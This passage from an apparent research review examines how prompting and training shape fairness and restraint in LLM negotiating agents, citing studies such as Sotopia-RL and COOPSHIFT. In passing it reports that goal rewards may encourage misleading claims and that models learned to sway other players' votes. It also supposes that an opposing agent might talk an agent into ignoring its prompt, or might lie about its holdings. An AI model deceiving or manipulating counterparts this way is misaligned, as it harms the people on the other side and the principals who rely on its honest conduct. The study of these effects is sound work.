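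Tennant et al., in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, describe a further trade-off. A fixed moral reward is inexpensive because training is automatic, and anyone can inspect its values, but it is simple and cannot adapt to users who want different things. They propose combining it with a learned reward model (a separate model that predicts how good an answer is), which could reflect each user's moral preferences.

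### Training on social skill

A developer may hope that a model trained to be good with people will also treat them fairly. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on role-played conversations in which each speaker has a private goal, such as making a sale. They did this in four steps:

1. GPT models held conversations with copies of themselves, and a judge model scored how well each speaker achieved its goal.
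2. A model read each finished conversation and gave every remark a share of the credit, from 0 to 1. A remark with a share of 0.5 in a conversation that scored 9 out of 10 earned 4.5 points. Remarks also earned points for maintaining the relationship and for gaining knowledge, and the researchers averaged the three scores after putting them on the same scale.
3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict this average from the conversation up to that remark.
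4. Qwen first learned to imitate the GPT conversations, then practised with reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

On the hardest scenarios, GPT-4o gave the model trained on all three rewards 7.81 out of 10 for achieving its goals, compared with 7.21 for one trained on the goal reward alone. The first model also scored higher on relationships, with 3.41 compared with 2.49. These scores suggest that rewarding good relations helped the agent achieve its goals, but GPT-4o had also helped to produce the training data, and human raters gave the two models nearly the same score for achieving their goals, 5.89 and 5.80.

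These scores don't measure self-restraint, since a pleasant negotiator can still take most of the money. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better outcome, so a reward for achieving goals may encourage such claims. To find out whether the training made the model fairer, researchers would need to record what the other side got.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models on games such as Avalon, in which players have hidden roles and try to work out whom to trust. The training improved social reasoning, but how it did so depended on the reward. In separate voting tasks, models learned to influence other players' decisions when they were explicitly rewarded for it. These results suggest that the choice of reward is decisive, so a developer who wants restraint would be safer rewarding it directly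 than expecting it as a by-product of social skill.

### What ordinary post-training does

Most language models receive no training aimed at fairness in games, but ordinary post-training affects how they play. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of seven small open-weight models: the base model, the version after fine-tuning on examples, and a later version also trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds together and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40.

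The table shows how often they cooperated when they could see 40 rounds and the payoffs most favoured cooperation. In the common-pool game, cooperating means taking less. In the donation game, it means giving up some of one's own payoff to give the other players a larger benefit. In the volunteer game, one player's sacrifice is enough to benefit everyone.

| Game | Base | After examples | After preferences or rewards |
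|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 43% | 42% |
| Common pool | 68% | 31% | 24% |
| Donation | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| Volunteer | 81% | 52% | 46% |

Cooperation also fell more in post-trained models when they were shown a longer history. Across six games, showing 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after fine-tuning on examples and 11 points after the later training. Liu and colleagues suggest that one agent's defection may lead others to withdraw, and that their withdrawal then appears in the history and discourages everyone further.

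These results count against Araujo and Uhlig's proposed explanation for generous ultimatum offers, that post-training simply makes models more accommodating. However, some of the base models' cooperation may be noise. In the donation game, they cooperated 53% to 54% of the time however much good a donation did, which is close to chance. Post-training may have taught the models to pay attention to the payoffs, which in these games often means cooperating less.

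A single decision can give a misleading impression of a model. In one-off public goods games, the versions trained on preferences or rewards contributed about 9 percentage points more often than those trained only on examples. This difference disappeared when the games were repeated.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models' restraint depends on expecting another round. They showed the models the same past moves and told them either that the round was the last or that another would almost certainly follow. In the common-pool game, the versions with the most training held back 25 percentage points more often when they expected another round, so much of their restraint seems to have been strategic. However, the prompts about another round also told the models to maximize their long-run points, which may explain part of the difference. In the public goods game, changing the prompt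 made little difference on average.

Post-training can also make a model a worse guide to how people behave. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) argues that aligned models reflect how people should choose more than how they do choose. In detailed results for 13 pairs of base and aligned models, the base model matched human choices better in 11 pairs for matrix games (games such as the prisoner's dilemma, whose payoffs fit in a small table). The aligned model did better in nine pairs for choices between lotteries. In a negotiation, an agent that expects people to behave as they should may concede too much or misjudge which offers they will refuse.

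### Choosing between a prompt and training

A prompt takes almost no effort to write, but the developer has to test it in each role and with each wording. Training requires data, a reward and repeated runs, and the developer has to test the resulting model just as thoroughly. A prompt also works immediately with a model that the developer can't retrain.

The effects of training should last longer than those of a prompt, because deleting a sentence from the prompt doesn't undo them. But later training can. Liu and colleagues followed one model through seven stages of training and found that a late stage intended to improve instruction following raised its cooperation again. A company that trains an agent to hold back would therefore have to repeat its tests after every later update.

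The effects of prompting and training don't reliably carry over to other situations. The same description made proposers much more selfish and barely affected responders. Moral training improved answers to new dilemmas, but a developer would still have to check whether the model shares money when sharing lowers its own payoff.

Ordinary post-training does little to stop a model from acting greedily when a user asks it to. All 17 models Ferraz tested made fewer fair offers as the description they were given became more selfish. Researchers could test whether fairness training helps by giving a model the level 5 description before and after that training. Someone with access to the model could also retrain it to be selfish, since the method that teaches GPT-4o to act as *homo moralis* can also teach it to act as a purely selfish player.

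Complete resistance would be undesirable, because a person selling a car may legitimately want an agent that bargains hard. A better aim is an agent that bargains hard when asked but refuses to lie or break the law. In *Project Deal*, however, requests for aggressive bargaining had little measurable effect.

### Will others exploit an agent that holds back?

An agent that gives way easily invites others to demand more, and changing its character may do little to prevent this. Even at level 5, Ferraz's responders accepted the uneven split 75% of the time, so a proposer who offered it earned €24 on average, compared with €20 from an even split. Accepting €8 rather than nothing makes sense in a single game, but an agent known for doing so will keep getting low offers.

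**Conditional generosity.** One remedy is to be generous only to those who are generous in return. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent could begin by cooperating and then copy its partner's previous move. A partner that always defects could exploit it only once. But if two such agents play together and one defects by mistake, they take turns defecting from then on, and each averages 2 points per round instead of 3.

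The agent can avoid this by occasionally forgiving defections. If it cooperates after a quarter of its partner's defections, a partner that always defects averages 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 points per round, less than the 3 points from cooperating. Constant defection earns less than cooperation as long as the agent forgives fewer than two-thirds of defections. Against a partner that always defects, an agent that forgives a quarter of the time loses only a quarter of a point per round by doing so.

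Conditional generosity can also fade when each agent gives slightly less than the others. If everyone contributes 90% of the group's previous average, contributions fall to about 35% of their starting level after ten rounds. Liu and colleagues cite human experiments in which such incomplete matching helped drive contributions down. Their own models contributed less on average when they could see past records, even in a final round, so the models may need training to restore cooperation more than to withdraw it.

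Matching the other player's generosity cannot guide the dictator in a dictator game, because the recipient has no chance to be generous first. An advantaged agent therefore also needs a rule for how to treat people who cannot give anything back.

**Limits set by the principal.** The person an agent represents can decide in advance how much the agent may give away. The owner of the ruby in Anthropic's marketplace, who would have accepted $35, could forbid any sale below $55. A buyer willing to pay $65 could then talk the agent into giving up at most $10. But if the buyer values the ruby at only $50, the limit prevents a sale that would have benefited both sides. A budget for concessions, such as $10 a week, avoids this problem if the agent can estimate how much it is conceding. Software outside the model should enforce the limit, because the other side may persuade the agent to ignore an instruction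 in its prompt.

**Restraint only when ahead.** In principle, other agents can't push an agent below an equal share if it has a guilt weight but no general wish to please. In Harvest, however, selfish agents exploited guilt-averse learners.

The agent also has to know who is ahead. Suppose it has 100 points and another agent has 60. If it gives 20, both have 80. If the other agent hides its points and claims to have none, the agent gives 50 and is left with 50, while the other has 110. The lie gains the other agent 30 points, or only 10 if the principal has capped gifts at 30.
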